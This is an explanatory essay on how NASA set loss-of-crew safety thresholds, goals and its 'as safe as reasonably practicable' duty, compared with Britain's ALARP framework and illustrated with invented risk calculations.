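# NASA's safety threshold, safety goal and the duty to reduce risk beyond the minimum

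## Tolerable risk and loss-of-crew probability

In 2009 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent panel that advises NASA and the US Congress on safety, urged NASA to state how much risk it would accept when sending people into space. The panel believed managers and engineers needed such figures to judge "how safe is safe enough". *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011) reproduces the recommendation. NASA responded around 2011 by setting a safety threshold, the highest risk it will tolerate when a new spacecraft first enters operation, and a stricter safety goal for the longer run. Its handbook for safety engineers also set out a duty to keep making the spacecraft safer wherever reasonably practicable, even after it has met both the threshold and the goal.

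### What the number measures

NASA's safety threshold and safety goal both apply to the loss-of-crew probability. The Space.com article *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* defines this as the chance that a mission kills or permanently disables one or more of the people aboard. Engineers usually write it as 1 in N. One death in a crew of four counts the same as four deaths. An accident that ruins the mission but leaves everyone unhurt counts only toward a separate measure, the probability of loss of mission.

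The figure is for a single mission, so a program that flies often runs a larger risk than the figure may suggest. Take 1 in 270, which NASA set as its threshold for missions to the International Space Station. A spacecraft that exactly meets it has a 269 in 270 chance of bringing its crew home safely from any one flight. The chance of 20 safe flights in a row is (269/270)^20, or about 93%, which leaves about a 7% chance of at least one loss. Over 100 flights the chance of at least one loss rises to about 31%. (This assumes the same risk on every flight. In practice the early flights of a new design are usually the most dangerous, because engineers have not yet found and fixed its flaws.)

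### Why NASA has to calculate it

No spacecraft flies often enough for its flight record to show that its loss-of-crew probability is as low as 1 in 270. To show this with 95% confidence, a vehicle that has never lost a crew would need a run of safe flights so long that a vehicle with a risk of exactly 1 in 270 would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Solving (1 − 1/270)^n = 0.05 gives n just over 807, so the vehicle would need 808 safe flights, whereas the space shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

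After 20 flights without a loss, the operator can rule out, at the same confidence, only a risk worse than about 1 in 7. Such a record also does little to distinguish safer vehicles from riskier ones. A spacecraft with a true risk of 1 in 90, three times the threshold, would have about an 80% chance of completing 20 flights without a loss, compared with 93% for one that just met the threshold.

Analysts therefore build the number up from its parts, by a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They begin by listing the accident scenarios that could kill or disable someone. For each scenario they then work out the chain of events, usually an initial failure followed by the failure of whatever was meant to protect the crew. The third step is to estimate a probability for each link, from tests, flight history, similar hardware or expert judgement, and to multiply along the chain. Finally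 they add up the scenarios. Here is an invented capsule with only three ways to lose a crew:

| Scenario | Initial failure | Protection also fails | Contribution to risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine fails during ascent | 1 in 100 | Escape system does not work: 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Debris damages the heat shield in orbit | 1 in 250 | Inspection misses the damage: 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 |
| A parachute does not open | 1 in 50 | Remaining parachutes cannot slow the capsule enough: 1 in 40 | 1 in 2,000 |

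The contributions add up to 0.0035, or about 1 in 286, so the capsule just meets a threshold of 1 in 270. A real assessment has far more scenarios, connected by more complicated logic, but the principle is the same. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, call such methods "synthetic" to distinguish them from "actuarial" methods, which use the accident record when it contains enough data. Analysts may put an upper bound on small remaining risks instead of modelling them.

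Because the input estimates are uncertain, analysts carry that uncertainty through the sum to produce a probability distribution for the total risk. NASA compares the mean of this distribution with its limits, and high risk values can pull the mean up sharply. If analysts thought a vehicle's true risk was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, the mean would be 0.0055, or about 1 in 182. The vehicle would fail a 1 in 270 limit even though the analysts gave it a 50% chance of being far safer than the limit requires.

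The method is useful largely because it allows comparisons. In the invented capsule, debris accounts for more than half the total risk. An inspection that missed damage one time in four instead of one time in two would lower the overall risk to 1 in 400, whereas perfect parachutes would lower it only to about 1 in 333. A designer with money for one improvement would choose the better inspection, and would probably make the same choice even if all the estimates were somewhat off.

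The total is more sensitive to omissions. If the analysts had overlooked a fourth scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the capsule's real risk would be about 1 in 222 and the capsule would miss the threshold, but the calculation would not show it. NASA's engineers later proposed a margin for risks of this kind. Under the agency's own rules for spacecraft that carry people, which Groen reproduces, calculated values can be only part of the case that a system is safe.

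### The British picture of tolerable risk

Even with a good estimate of a risk's probability, someone must still decide how much risk is too much. Britain worked out an answer for its nuclear power stations in the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

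HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People who accept a risk are content to take it more or less as it is, while those who tolerate one put up with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further when possible. For scale, HSE listed approximate yearly chances of death: 1 in 100 for someone who spends five hours climbing rocks alone every weekend, 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million from lightning.

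The approach spread from nuclear power to other industries, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set it out in general form, using a triangle with three regions. The top region is unacceptable, and HSE would rule out an activity there whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. The bottom region is broadly acceptable and covers risks that most people treat as trivial. The middle region is tolerable, and an activity there may go ahead provided that its operator keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and reviews it from time to time.

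HSE set the boundary for unacceptable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The broadly acceptable region begins at 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE also proposed treating an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It called all of these figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and warned that numerical estimates can mislead when used alone.

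HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, so even in some of the most dangerous industries the risk was less than a tenth of the limit for workers. Most of the practical pressure on operators therefore comes from ALARP. HSE would not usually demand more of an operator whose risks are below the lower boundary, and so broadly acceptable, but the law still requires the operator to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

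### What "reasonably practicable" means

The phrase "reasonably practicable" got its legal meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The court held that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. Under ALARP the presumption favours the precaution, and a measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits, which would rule it out under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

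HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. For ordinary hazards, inspectors usually check whether the operator follows recognised good practice. They weigh cost against risk from first principles mainly when the technology is new, the hazard is large or the situation is complicated.

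How gross is gross? HSE has no formula, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb that go back to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, costs may reach up to three times the benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. For the public the factor is two where the risk is low and ten where it is high. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten workers, and a new valve would halve that chance for the next 20 years. On average the valve saves a tenth of a life. At the value HSE used in 2001, about £1 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £100,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a valve costing £250,000, whereas a factor of three would make the plant install it. (The example leaves out discounting and damage to the plant.)

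The test is old but still disputed. In 2011 the UK's highest court called it an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, according to Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon. HSE's guidance still relies on it. In nuclear power, critics complain that excessive caution has stretched ALARP beyond what is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have an expert panel clarify by June how the nuclear sector should apply terms such as "broadly acceptable". It would keep the three-region framework unchanged. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

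### From nuclear safety to NASA

American nuclear regulation had its own precedents. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures as less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and less than 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. For routine exposure, the commission has for 50 years combined fixed dose limits with a duty to keep doses below them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the commission proposes to drop the duty and keep the limits.

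NASA's scheme also combines a limit with a duty to do better than the limit. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, the threshold is the minimum level of safety a new system must offer when NASA decides whether to acquire it, and the goal is the level NASA considers acceptable for repeated missions. Between the two, the program must keep improving the system, so the minimum tolerable level of safety rises over the system's life. A separate duty is to make the system "as safe as reasonably practicable" (ASARP), which Dezfuli and colleagues describe as closely related to ALARP and ALARA. Groen draws the scheme as a line with three zones: intolerable beyond the threshold, a "safety improvement regime" between threshold and goal, and acceptable for the long term below the goal.

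NASA's framework resembles HSE's triangle but differs in three ways. First, HSE's individual limits apply to one person over one year, while NASA's apply to a whole crew over one mission. An astronaut who flew once a year with a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew could face nearly four times the risk that HSE considers unacceptable for most workers. Second, a British operator may stay in the middle region indefinitely if the risk remains ALARP, whereas NASA expects a spacecraft to move through its middle zone towards the goal. Third, British inspectors usually stop asking for further reductions once a risk is broadly acceptable, but under NASA's handbook, the ASARP duty applies in full however safe the system already is.

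NASA also differs from HSE in that it judges its own risks. It sets the limits for its missions, decides whether a vehicle has met them, and is the customer that wants the vehicle to fly. HSE regulates other people's factories and power stations under an Act of Parliament, and the courts can overrule its reading of the law. HSE can also check its limits for workers against a yearly count of deaths across whole industries, while NASA usually has only a calculation and a handful of flights.

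## 2006 to 2011: how NASA came to set a threshold and a goal

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2009 request for a figure followed a complaint about the space shuttle. At a 2006 meeting at the Kennedy Space Center, the panel examined the risk assessments NASA used to decide whether to launch. NASA knew of 569 potentially catastrophic hazards, but its discussions before the most recent launch had focused heavily on two of them, and nobody had assessed the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. In its recommendation, which Groen reproduces, the panel also complained that NASA was using a patchwork of tools, that programs defined the categories in their risk charts differently, and that managers had little guidance on which risks to accept.

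Looking at hazards one at a time can be misleading, as some invented figures show. Suppose each of the two hazards under debate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the shuttle, and each of the other 567 had a 1 in 100,000 chance. A manager who looked at any one of the 567 would probably let the launch go ahead. Together, though, the 567 carry a risk of about 1 in 176, nearly three times the 1 in 500 risk from the two under debate. Eliminating those two would reduce the total risk only from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 176.

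The panel asked NASA for a process for consistently considering the total risk of a launch. It did not yet ask for a limit on that risk.

### From required backups to estimated risk

In May 2008 NASA issued NPR 8705.2B, a new version of its rules for "human-rating", the process of making sure that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. According to the panel, earlier rules prescribed how to create a safe design and relied mainly on redundancy, meaning backup parts that take over when others fail. The 2008 rules required developers to analyse the risks and use the results to shape the design. A spacecraft still had to tolerate failures, but safety and engineering analysis would now determine how many and by what means.

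If a spacecraft has two flight computers that fail independently, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a mission, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a software fault disables every computer aboard, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1 in 909. A third computer would lower it only to about 1 in 999. A rule that demanded two backups for everything would require the third computer, even though better software testing might reduce the risk to the crew far more.

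Sometimes the analysis leads engineers to add hardware. Jeff Hanley, who managed Constellation, the program then building NASA's next crew vehicles, gave an example in testimony printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Ensuring the Safety of Human Spaceflight* (2010). Engineers on the program's Ares I rocket combined a hazard analysis with a probabilistic one to study how the spent booster separates. As a result, they increased the number of booster deceleration motors from eight to ten.

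The panel applauded the new approach, which it thought would expose risks earlier and leave designers freer to find efficient solutions. But it is harder to check that a vehicle is "sufficiently safe" than to count its backup computers, and in early 2009 the panel warned that the approach was viable only if people agreed on what the phrase meant. NPR 8705.2B left the judgement to each program, so two programs could follow the rules and accept very different levels of risk. The panel worried especially about vehicles from companies or other countries, on which NASA might later want to fly its own astronauts.

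The panel therefore recommended that NASA itself state the acceptable risk levels, with confidence intervals, for each category of activity, such as cargo flights and human flights. It also recommended that NASA share these levels with outside developers, so that they would know the criteria for carrying NASA's people. As a starting point, the panel suggested the thresholds that Constellation had already set for its own missions.

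This was one of several objections to the human-rating rules. The log in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Recommendations* shows that by late 2008 the panel had made recommendations on an independent assessment of the rules, on guidelines and training, and on making one office responsible for implementing the rules. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported in 2009 that the panel had also asked for a formal link between the rules and NASA's technical standards, and that NASA had started a revision.

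### What NASA told Congress in 2009

By the end of 2009, commercial crew vehicles were a serious prospect. NASA expected to retire the shuttle in 2010, and the Augustine committee, an independent group that had just reviewed the agency's plans, thought companies could be carrying astronauts to orbit by 2016. Under a 2008 law, NASA already had to use commercial crew services as far as practicable, provided the companies had shown they could meet its safety requirements. A briefing paper for a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December noted that the government had not yet proposed a way to certify such vehicles.

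Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, told the hearing that any vehicle carrying NASA astronauts to or from orbit would have to be human-rated. This did not give companies a fixed list of requirements. NASA's engineering, safety and medical authorities would decide which standards applied to each vehicle. Working out the safety requirements for Constellation had taken more than six months in 2008, and O'Connor expected them to keep changing as NASA learned more about the design. (NASA had begun writing a more concise set of technical requirements for both its own vehicles and commercial ones.)

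O'Connor also argued that a reliable vehicle was not enough. After three fatal accidents, NASA wanted every crew to have "a fighting chance for survival" when something went wrong, whether or not anyone had foreseen the problem. NPR 8705.2B made crew survival a top-level requirement. A limit on loss-of-crew probability fits this aim because a good escape system lowers that probability even if the rocket fails just as often.

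By then, station crews were travelling mainly on Russia's Soyuz. O'Connor put its crew safety record at about 98% for all versions since 1967, or roughly one loss in 50 flights. That figure combines different models flown over four decades, so it is a poor estimate of the risk in 2009. His prepared statement included no other figure for crew safety and no level of risk that NASA would accept in a new vehicle.

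A contractor needed such a figure early. In its *Annual Report for 2010* (2011), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel considered what would happen if NASA had little involvement during development and judged safety only once the vehicle was complete. The panel suggested that NASA tell the contractor whether the design was on course before the contractor had spent billions of dollars.

### What the amended rules require

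NASA answered the panel's 2009 recommendation on 15 March 2010 and reviewed its risk tolerances for human spaceflight that year. By the end of 2011, paragraph 3.2.2 of an amended NPR 8705.2B required a space system to meet probabilistic criteria "derived from the Agency-level safety goals and safety thresholds". Each program would still have its own criteria, but they would now come from limits that NASA had set centrally.

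The threshold is NASA's test for acquiring a system, and according to the panel, a program that breached it would normally face cancellation. While a system falls short of the goal, the program must run what Dezfuli and colleagues call "proactive safety upgrade and improvement programs". They give two reasons for having both a threshold and a goal: a newly flown design is typically too risky to accept in the long run, and programs can reduce that risk substantially as they learn from flights.

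NPR 8705.2B gives no timetable for getting from the threshold to the goal, so a program could satisfy the rule by making steady improvements and still never reach the goal. There was also little time to make them. NASA hoped to keep the station in service until 2020, and a commercial vehicle that entered service at the start of 2016 and flew 210-day missions back to back would have made only eight or nine flights by the end of 2020.

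Paragraph 3.2.2 also requires programs to meet their criteria "with a specified degree of certainty", so whoever sets a criterion must state how sure analysts need to be that it is met. Because the calculation can be only part of the safety case, NASA can reject a vehicle for a bad result but cannot accept one on a good result alone.

### The figures for flights to the station

A 2011 decision memorandum for NASA's Administrator, Charles Bolden, covered the threshold and goal for carrying crews to the International Space Station. Dezfuli and colleagues describe its method but do not give its figures. The memorandum specified the mean loss-of-crew probability as the measure and required analysts to use NASA-accepted methods similar to those of the shuttle, station and Constellation programs. Without a common method, a company could improve its result by choosing more favorable assumptions.

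However, meeting a limit on the mean does not guarantee any particular degree of certainty that the true risk is within that limit. Suppose analysts describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve common in this kind of work, and give a 5% chance that the true risk is more than five times their median estimate. If the mean is exactly 1 in 270, they would give about a 31% chance that the true risk is worse than 1 in 270, and a 5% chance that it is worse than about 1 in 87. The confidence intervals that the panel had requested in 2009 would show this spread.

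The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is the best source for the figures. In January 2011 it reported that NASA had chosen three levels for a 210-day mission to the station. The last column below is calculated from those levels and assumes the same risk on every flight.

| Level | Purpose | Chance of losing the crew on one mission | Chance of at least one loss in 20 missions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
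| Acquisition threshold | Highest risk that NASA will tolerate | 1 in 150 | 12.5% |
| Design requirement | Level that designers must build to | 1 in 270 | 7.2% |
| Long-term goal | Level to reach through continued improvement | 1 in 750 | 2.6% |

The design requirement is stricter than the threshold in order to leave a buffer. If designers calculate a vehicle's risk as 1 in 270, the actual risk could be 80% higher and still be within the 1 in 150 threshold. NASA's later study of the shuttle's history suggests that the error on early flights can be much larger than that. People have often called 1 in 270 the threshold ever since it went into the commercial crew contracts, but in January 2011 it was the design requirement.

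The panel liked the idea of several levels, since safety is a matter of degree and knowledge of a vehicle should grow with use. It disliked the figures because they improved on the shuttle by less than it expected, given that the shuttle was a complex 30-year-old design with no abort system. The panel also worried that the figures covered only the risk that analysts could calculate. It believed that unidentified hazards had historically made up most of the risk of human spaceflight, so a design needed a substantial margin for them.

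The panel therefore said that NASA should re-examine the levels and find out whether they were the best that future spacecraft could reasonably provide. It wanted a documented reason for each level, an incentive for continuous improvement, and a process for deciding which improvements to make. It also wanted NASA to explain the levels by comparing them with risks that people had accepted in the past.

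The panel offered no figures of its own, so it is hard to judge how far NASA's fell short of what was technically possible. The panel's test resembles the British one of reasonable practicability, which NASA applies to a system's design as a separate duty. If NASA had set the threshold at the best level that designers could reasonably achieve, the threshold would have duplicated much of that duty, but a promising vehicle that fell slightly short would normally have faced cancellation. NASA replied on 3 May 2011, and the panel responded on 14 December. The panel's log now lists the recommendation as closed.

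### What remained unsettled in December 2011

The same month, Frank Groen, of NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, gave a presentation on problems that the policy had left open. One was which stage of a vehicle's life the estimate should describe. An estimate for the first flight has to include the risk that the design has a systemic flaw or that the engineers have assumed something false, because no flight has yet tested the design. By the time of an operational flight, earlier missions have validated much of the design. An estimate of "design capability" treats the vehicle as mature, with only uncontrollable risks remaining.

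The choice can decide whether a vehicle passes. For example, a vehicle's random failures might carry a constant risk of 1 in 600, while undiscovered flaws add 1 in 100 on the first flight, 1 in 400 once it is operational, and nothing when it is mature. The total risk is then about 1 in 86 for the first flight, 1 in 240 for an operational flight and 1 in 600 for the mature design. The vehicle would fail a limit of 1 in 150 on the first-flight estimate, meet that limit but not one of 1 in 270 on the operational estimate, and meet both on the mature estimate.

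According to Groen, past programs had assumed a mature system. The threshold, however, is meant for vehicles that are just entering service. If NASA based its limits on those programs' calculations, holding a new vehicle's first-flight estimate to the same limits would be a much stricter test than the older vehicles had faced.

Groen thought that most of the risk in a new design comes from lack of validation, and much less from random failures. Analysts cannot explicitly model many of the accident scenarios involved. He expected the estimated risk to start very high but fall faster than statistical models of reliability growth would indicate.

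He described this high initial risk as a problem of external communication as well as a technical one. NASA would be telling the public that a new spacecraft was most dangerous just as it began to carry people, perhaps with a risk figure several times worse than the mature design's. Publishing only the mature figure would avoid alarming the public but give a false impression of the early flights. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2009* (2010) had already listed candid public communication about the risks of human spaceflight among the significant issues facing NASA.

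Engineers were still debating how to model and test for the missing risk, and Groen listed allowances, discount factors and new types of model among the options. In the meantime, he expected NASA to decide whether to accept a vehicle by relying heavily on older methods, including design standards, control of individual hazards, quality programs and flight demonstrations.

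## 2011: the handbook's two tests of adequate safety

A month before Groen's presentation, NASA (2011) published the first volume of its *System Safety Handbook*, which set out a general framework for judging when a system is safe enough. NASA promised a second volume of detailed guidance for 2012 but did not publish it until November 2014. That volume (NASA, 2014) added practical advice and worked examples.

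The handbook calls a system "adequately safe" only if it meets a minimum tolerable level of safety and is as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP). The threshold and the goal determine the minimum, but not whether a system is ASARP. A vehicle could be safer than both figures require and still fail the second test because its designers passed up an easy improvement. Dezfuli and colleagues defend the second test on ethical grounds, arguing that it is hard to justify accepting a level of safety that somebody could easily improve.

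Both volumes are guidance, unlike NPR 8705.2B, which is binding. NASA presented the 2014 volume as a description of how its engineers might work about ten years later, and expected the approach to add around 1% to a system's lifetime cost. Managers could still accept or reject a system's risk whether or not anyone had followed the handbook.

### The minimum tolerable level of safety

NASA defines the safety threshold as "the maximum tolerable probability of harm or loss from all sources of risk" when a system first enters operation. The safety goal is the equivalent figure for a system that has operated long enough for engineers to find and correct the important risks they had missed. Because "all sources" includes unidentified risks, the handbook proposes a margin between the threshold and the risk that analysts calculate.

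The definitions cover more than the loss of a crew. A program might set a minimum level of safety against contaminating another planet or losing a vital piece of equipment. For less serious losses, such as that of a replaceable machine, NASA suggests that a program may need no minimum and can rely on ASARP alone.

The minimum is only partly a judgement about how much risk people should put up with. Whoever sets it should also consider what engineers can achieve with the available money and technology. NASA gives a worked example for a new vehicle that carries crews to low Earth orbit:

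- The calculation starts from the space shuttle's early risk from known causes, about 0.02 per flight.
- It doubles this figure to allow for risks that the analysts would miss.
- It then cuts the result by 80%, because the new vehicle would have a launch escape system to carry the crew away from a failing rocket.

The resulting threshold is 0.008, or 1 in 125, and the goal is 0.002, or 1 in 500. Judging by the history of earlier rockets, a vehicle would need about 125 flights to mature. NASA offers these figures to illustrate the method, not as policy.

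Under the 2014 volume, the organisation that commissions a system should attach a timeframe, or a profile of expected improvement, to each goal, which partly makes up for the lack of a timetable in NPR 8705.2B. The choice of profile can greatly change the chance of losing a crew. Suppose the vehicle in NASA's example flies 125 times and its risk is always the highest allowed. If the allowed risk falls from the threshold to the goal by the same percentage with every flight, the chance of losing at least one crew is about 42%. If it stays at the threshold until the last flight, the chance is about 63%, and if it is at the goal from the first flight, about 22%.

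Few crewed spacecraft will ever fly 125 times. A commercial vehicle might have made about nine flights to the station by the end of 2020. On the steadily falling curve, the minimum after nine flights would have tightened only from 1 in 125 to 1 in 138.

### The trade-off between safety and everything else

A system is ASARP if making it any safer would require an "intolerable or disproportionate deterioration" in its cost, schedule or technical performance, such as the weight of cargo a vehicle can carry.

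Dezfuli and colleagues explain this with a graph on which every possible design is a point. One axis measures safety and the other combines cost, schedule and technical performance. Engineers can discard any design that is worse than another on both axes. The remaining designs form a curve called the efficient frontier, along which more safety requires sacrifices on the other axis. The ASARP region lies towards the safe end of this curve, just before the sacrifices become intolerable.

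Here is an invented example in which only cost matters. A basic capsule costs $2 billion and has a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 100. Backup valves would cost $200 million and reduce this to 1 in 200. A stronger heat shield would then cost $400 million and reduce it to 1 in 300. Duplicating the life-support system would cost another $1.4 billion, but would reduce it only to 1 in 320.

For each reduction of 1 in 1,000 in the probability of losing the crew, the valves cost $40 million, the heat shield $240 million and the extra life support about $6.7 billion. Most managers would probably buy the valves and the heat shield and then stop, which gives a $2.6 billion capsule. A rival design that cost $2.7 billion and had a risk of 1 in 250 would not be on the curve, because the $2.6 billion capsule is cheaper and safer.

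"Intolerable" and "disproportionate" can lead to different answers. If the program has only $3 billion, the extra life support is intolerable because it breaks the budget. With $5 billion, the program could afford it, and the only objection would be the poor return on the money. The 2011 volume contains both ideas, and in 2014 NASA acknowledged the difficulty this creates. The word "disproportionate" is there so that a program doesn't have to make every improvement, however trivial, that fits within its limits on cost, schedule and weight.

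ASARP compares a design with the alternatives that engineers have identified, not with an absolute level of safety, so a team that looked at few alternatives could pass too easily. Everett (2026) therefore argues in *An Expected Value Approach to “As Safe as Reasonably Practicable”* that any claim to be ASARP depends on a sustained search for safer options, from the first concept studies until the program closes.

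The principle can also support waiving a safety requirement. For example, a rule might require every active part of a spacecraft to keep working after two failures. A contractor could ask NASA to waive the rule for some parts if an analysis showed that their extra backups made no discernible difference to the total risk. The contractor would also have to show that those backups offered no significant protection against risks the analysis had missed.

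### Passing one test and failing the other

NASA distinguishes four combinations of passing and failing the two tests. The invented capsule, with its three ways to lose a crew and total risk of 1 in 286, can illustrate all four. A better inspection for debris damage would lower its risk to 1 in 400. Suppose this inspection is cheap and the program could not afford any further improvement. Suppose also that the figures include all the capsule's risks, and that the minimum starts at 1 in 270 and later tightens to 1 in 750.

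| Minimum in force | Version of the capsule | Meets the minimum? | ASARP? | NASA's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 270 | Better inspection, 1 in 400 | Yes | Yes | Adequately safe |
| 1 in 270 | Original inspection, 1 in 286 | Yes | No | Sub-optimally safe as designed |
| 1 in 750 | Better inspection, 1 in 400 | No | Yes | Inherently unsafe type of system |
| 1 in 750 | Original inspection, 1 in 286 | No | No | Unsafe as designed |

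If the capsule still has the original inspection, its designers should adopt the better one under either limit. This makes the capsule adequately safe under the limit of 1 in 270. Under the limit of 1 in 750, the capsule is still not adequately safe, but the reason is no longer that it is a poor example of its type. It is that capsules of this type cannot be made safe enough at an acceptable cost.

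If a capsule is "inherently unsafe", NASA can look for a different kind of vehicle, abandon the mission or relax a limit. The handbook allows NASA and a contractor to negotiate the "relaxation of the safety requirements that are not satisfied", so a capsule with that label is not automatically grounded.

Both rows for the capsule with the better inspection describe the same vehicle. It goes from adequately safe to inherently unsafe only because the minimum has tightened to the level of the goal. Whether this would happen in practice depends on whether NASA treats the goal as a limit.

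### Target or delayed limit?

NASA's definition of the goal supports both readings. It describes the goal as "a target level of safety performance that is expected from continuous safety upgrades" and, in brackets, as the maximum tolerable probability of loss for a mature system. A system that misses the goal is therefore unsafe if the goal is a maximum, but only less safe than expected if it is a target.

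Other passages describe the goal as a limit that takes effect later. In its advice on setting the figures, NASA writes that safety goals "specify a minimum tolerable level of long-term safety performance". Dezfuli and colleagues likewise write that thresholds and goals "work together to establish a minimum tolerable level of safety", and they consider a system below that level unsafe.

The main reason to read the safety goal as an aspiration is the binding rule, NPR 8705.2B. Dezfuli and colleagues describe the goal under this rule as "the long-term target" for upgrade programs, which must continue "for the duration of the program or until the safety goals have been met". A program can therefore comply without ever reaching its goal. Dezfuli and colleagues also expect a program to argue that its upgrades will meet the goal at some reasonable point in the future, but they give no date.

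So the handbook describes a limit that takes effect later, while the rule imposes a duty to keep trying. Such a limit needs a date or a number of flights after which it applies, and the rule has neither. Unless NASA sets one for a particular program, the goal works as an aspiration, because nobody can show that the program has broken the limit.

### ASARP beyond the goal

NASA's scheme can easily be read as the British triangle with new labels, in which ASARP, like ALARP, applies to the middle band. This is partly because Groen draws a "safety improvement regime" between the threshold and the goal.

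In NASA's scheme, however, two duties apply when a system's safety is between the threshold and the goal. The duty to run an upgrade program can end once the system meets its goal, but the second duty, ASARP, continues after that. NASA describes ASARP as a mindset that "values safety improvement regardless of the current level of safety". Dezfuli and colleagues include in it a process of safety analysis that lasts for the life of the program.

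Suppose a vehicle has a goal of 1 in 750 and has already reached 1 in 900. A new lightweight material would then let engineers add a debris shield without reducing the cargo. The shield would cost little and lower the risk to 1 in 1,200. Even though the upgrade program is over, the vehicle would no longer be ASARP if NASA ignored the shield. The handbook's examples of opportunities to pursue include new materials like this one, better instruments for detecting faults, and new test facilities.

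ASARP also applies to systems that fail the minimum, but meeting it cannot make them adequately safe. NASA expects ASARP to raise the minimum over the long run, because when engineers show that a safer vehicle is practicable, people come to expect that level of safety from the next one.

NASA differs from Britain more in enforcement than in law, since the legal duty on British operators also extends to very small risks. The British test is stricter in one respect, because it uses "grossly disproportionate" where NASA's definition uses only "disproportionate". Dezfuli and colleagues do write that safety should carry more weight than cost, schedule or technical performance, but they do not say how much more.

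### An escape pod for the space shuttle

The handbook's main example of ASARP is set in an imaginary 1978, when the shuttle has a detailed design but no prototype hardware. Somebody proposes adding an escape pod that could bring seven astronauts home from any stage of a flight. NASA also imagines that analysts already have a detailed risk assessment of the kind it produced after the Columbia accident in 2003.

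The example sets a threshold of 1 in 100 for the total loss-of-crew probability. It reserves four-fifths of this for unknown and underappreciated risks, so the risk that analysts can calculate must be no higher than 1 in 500. The example assumes that the pod prevents 90% of crew losses. The contractor also argues that its safety management has improved enough to lower the total risk from five times the calculated risk to three times. The table shows the results.

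| Measure | Without the pod | With the pod | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculated loss-of-crew probability | 1 in 63 | 1 in 625 | 1 in 500 |
| Total loss-of-crew probability | 1 in 21 | 1 in 208 | 1 in 100 |
| Predicted program cost | $50 billion | $53 billion | $66 billion |
| Maximum payload | 60,000 lb | 44,000 lb | At least 50,000 lb |

The cost limit is about one-third of a $200 billion budget, with the rest set aside for overruns. The payload requirement also has a 10% margin, so designers should aim for 55,000 lb.

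Without the pod, the shuttle easily meets its limits on cost and payload but badly fails the threshold. With the pod, it meets the threshold and stays within the budget but can no longer carry the required payload. NASA leaves it to a manager in the agency to decide whether a payload 12% below the requirement is "practicable" and, if so, whether a tenfold reduction in risk makes up for the loss. If the manager rejects the pod, NASA must find another way to make the shuttle safer.

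The case for the pod is stronger than the table may suggest. NASA would need about 184 flights with the pod to carry as much cargo as 135 full flights without it. At the risks in the table, NASA would expect to lose between six and seven crews without the pod and about one with it, despite the extra flights. Both figures overstate the losses in a real program, because the risk would fall with experience. This argument fails if the 50,000 lb requirement comes from a single satellite that cannot be split between two flights.

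NASA first estimates the pod's weight at about 11,600 lb, based on a design for an Apollo escape capsule, but then uses 16,000 lb in the calculation. At the lower weight, the shuttle could carry 48,400 lb. That is only 3% below the requirement, so a manager would find it much harder to call the pod impracticable.

The 90% effectiveness matters just as much. The pod would have to prevent at least 87.5% of crew losses to bring the calculated risk down to 1 in 500. If it prevented 80%, the figure NASA uses for a launch escape system in its other example, the calculated risk would be about 1 in 313, which misses that limit. Whether the shuttle met the threshold would then depend on the contractor's claim about its safety management. If the total risk is three times the calculated risk, it is about 1 in 104, just within the threshold. If it is five times, it is about 1 in 63, and the manager would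 be giving up payload for a vehicle that was much safer but still missed the threshold.

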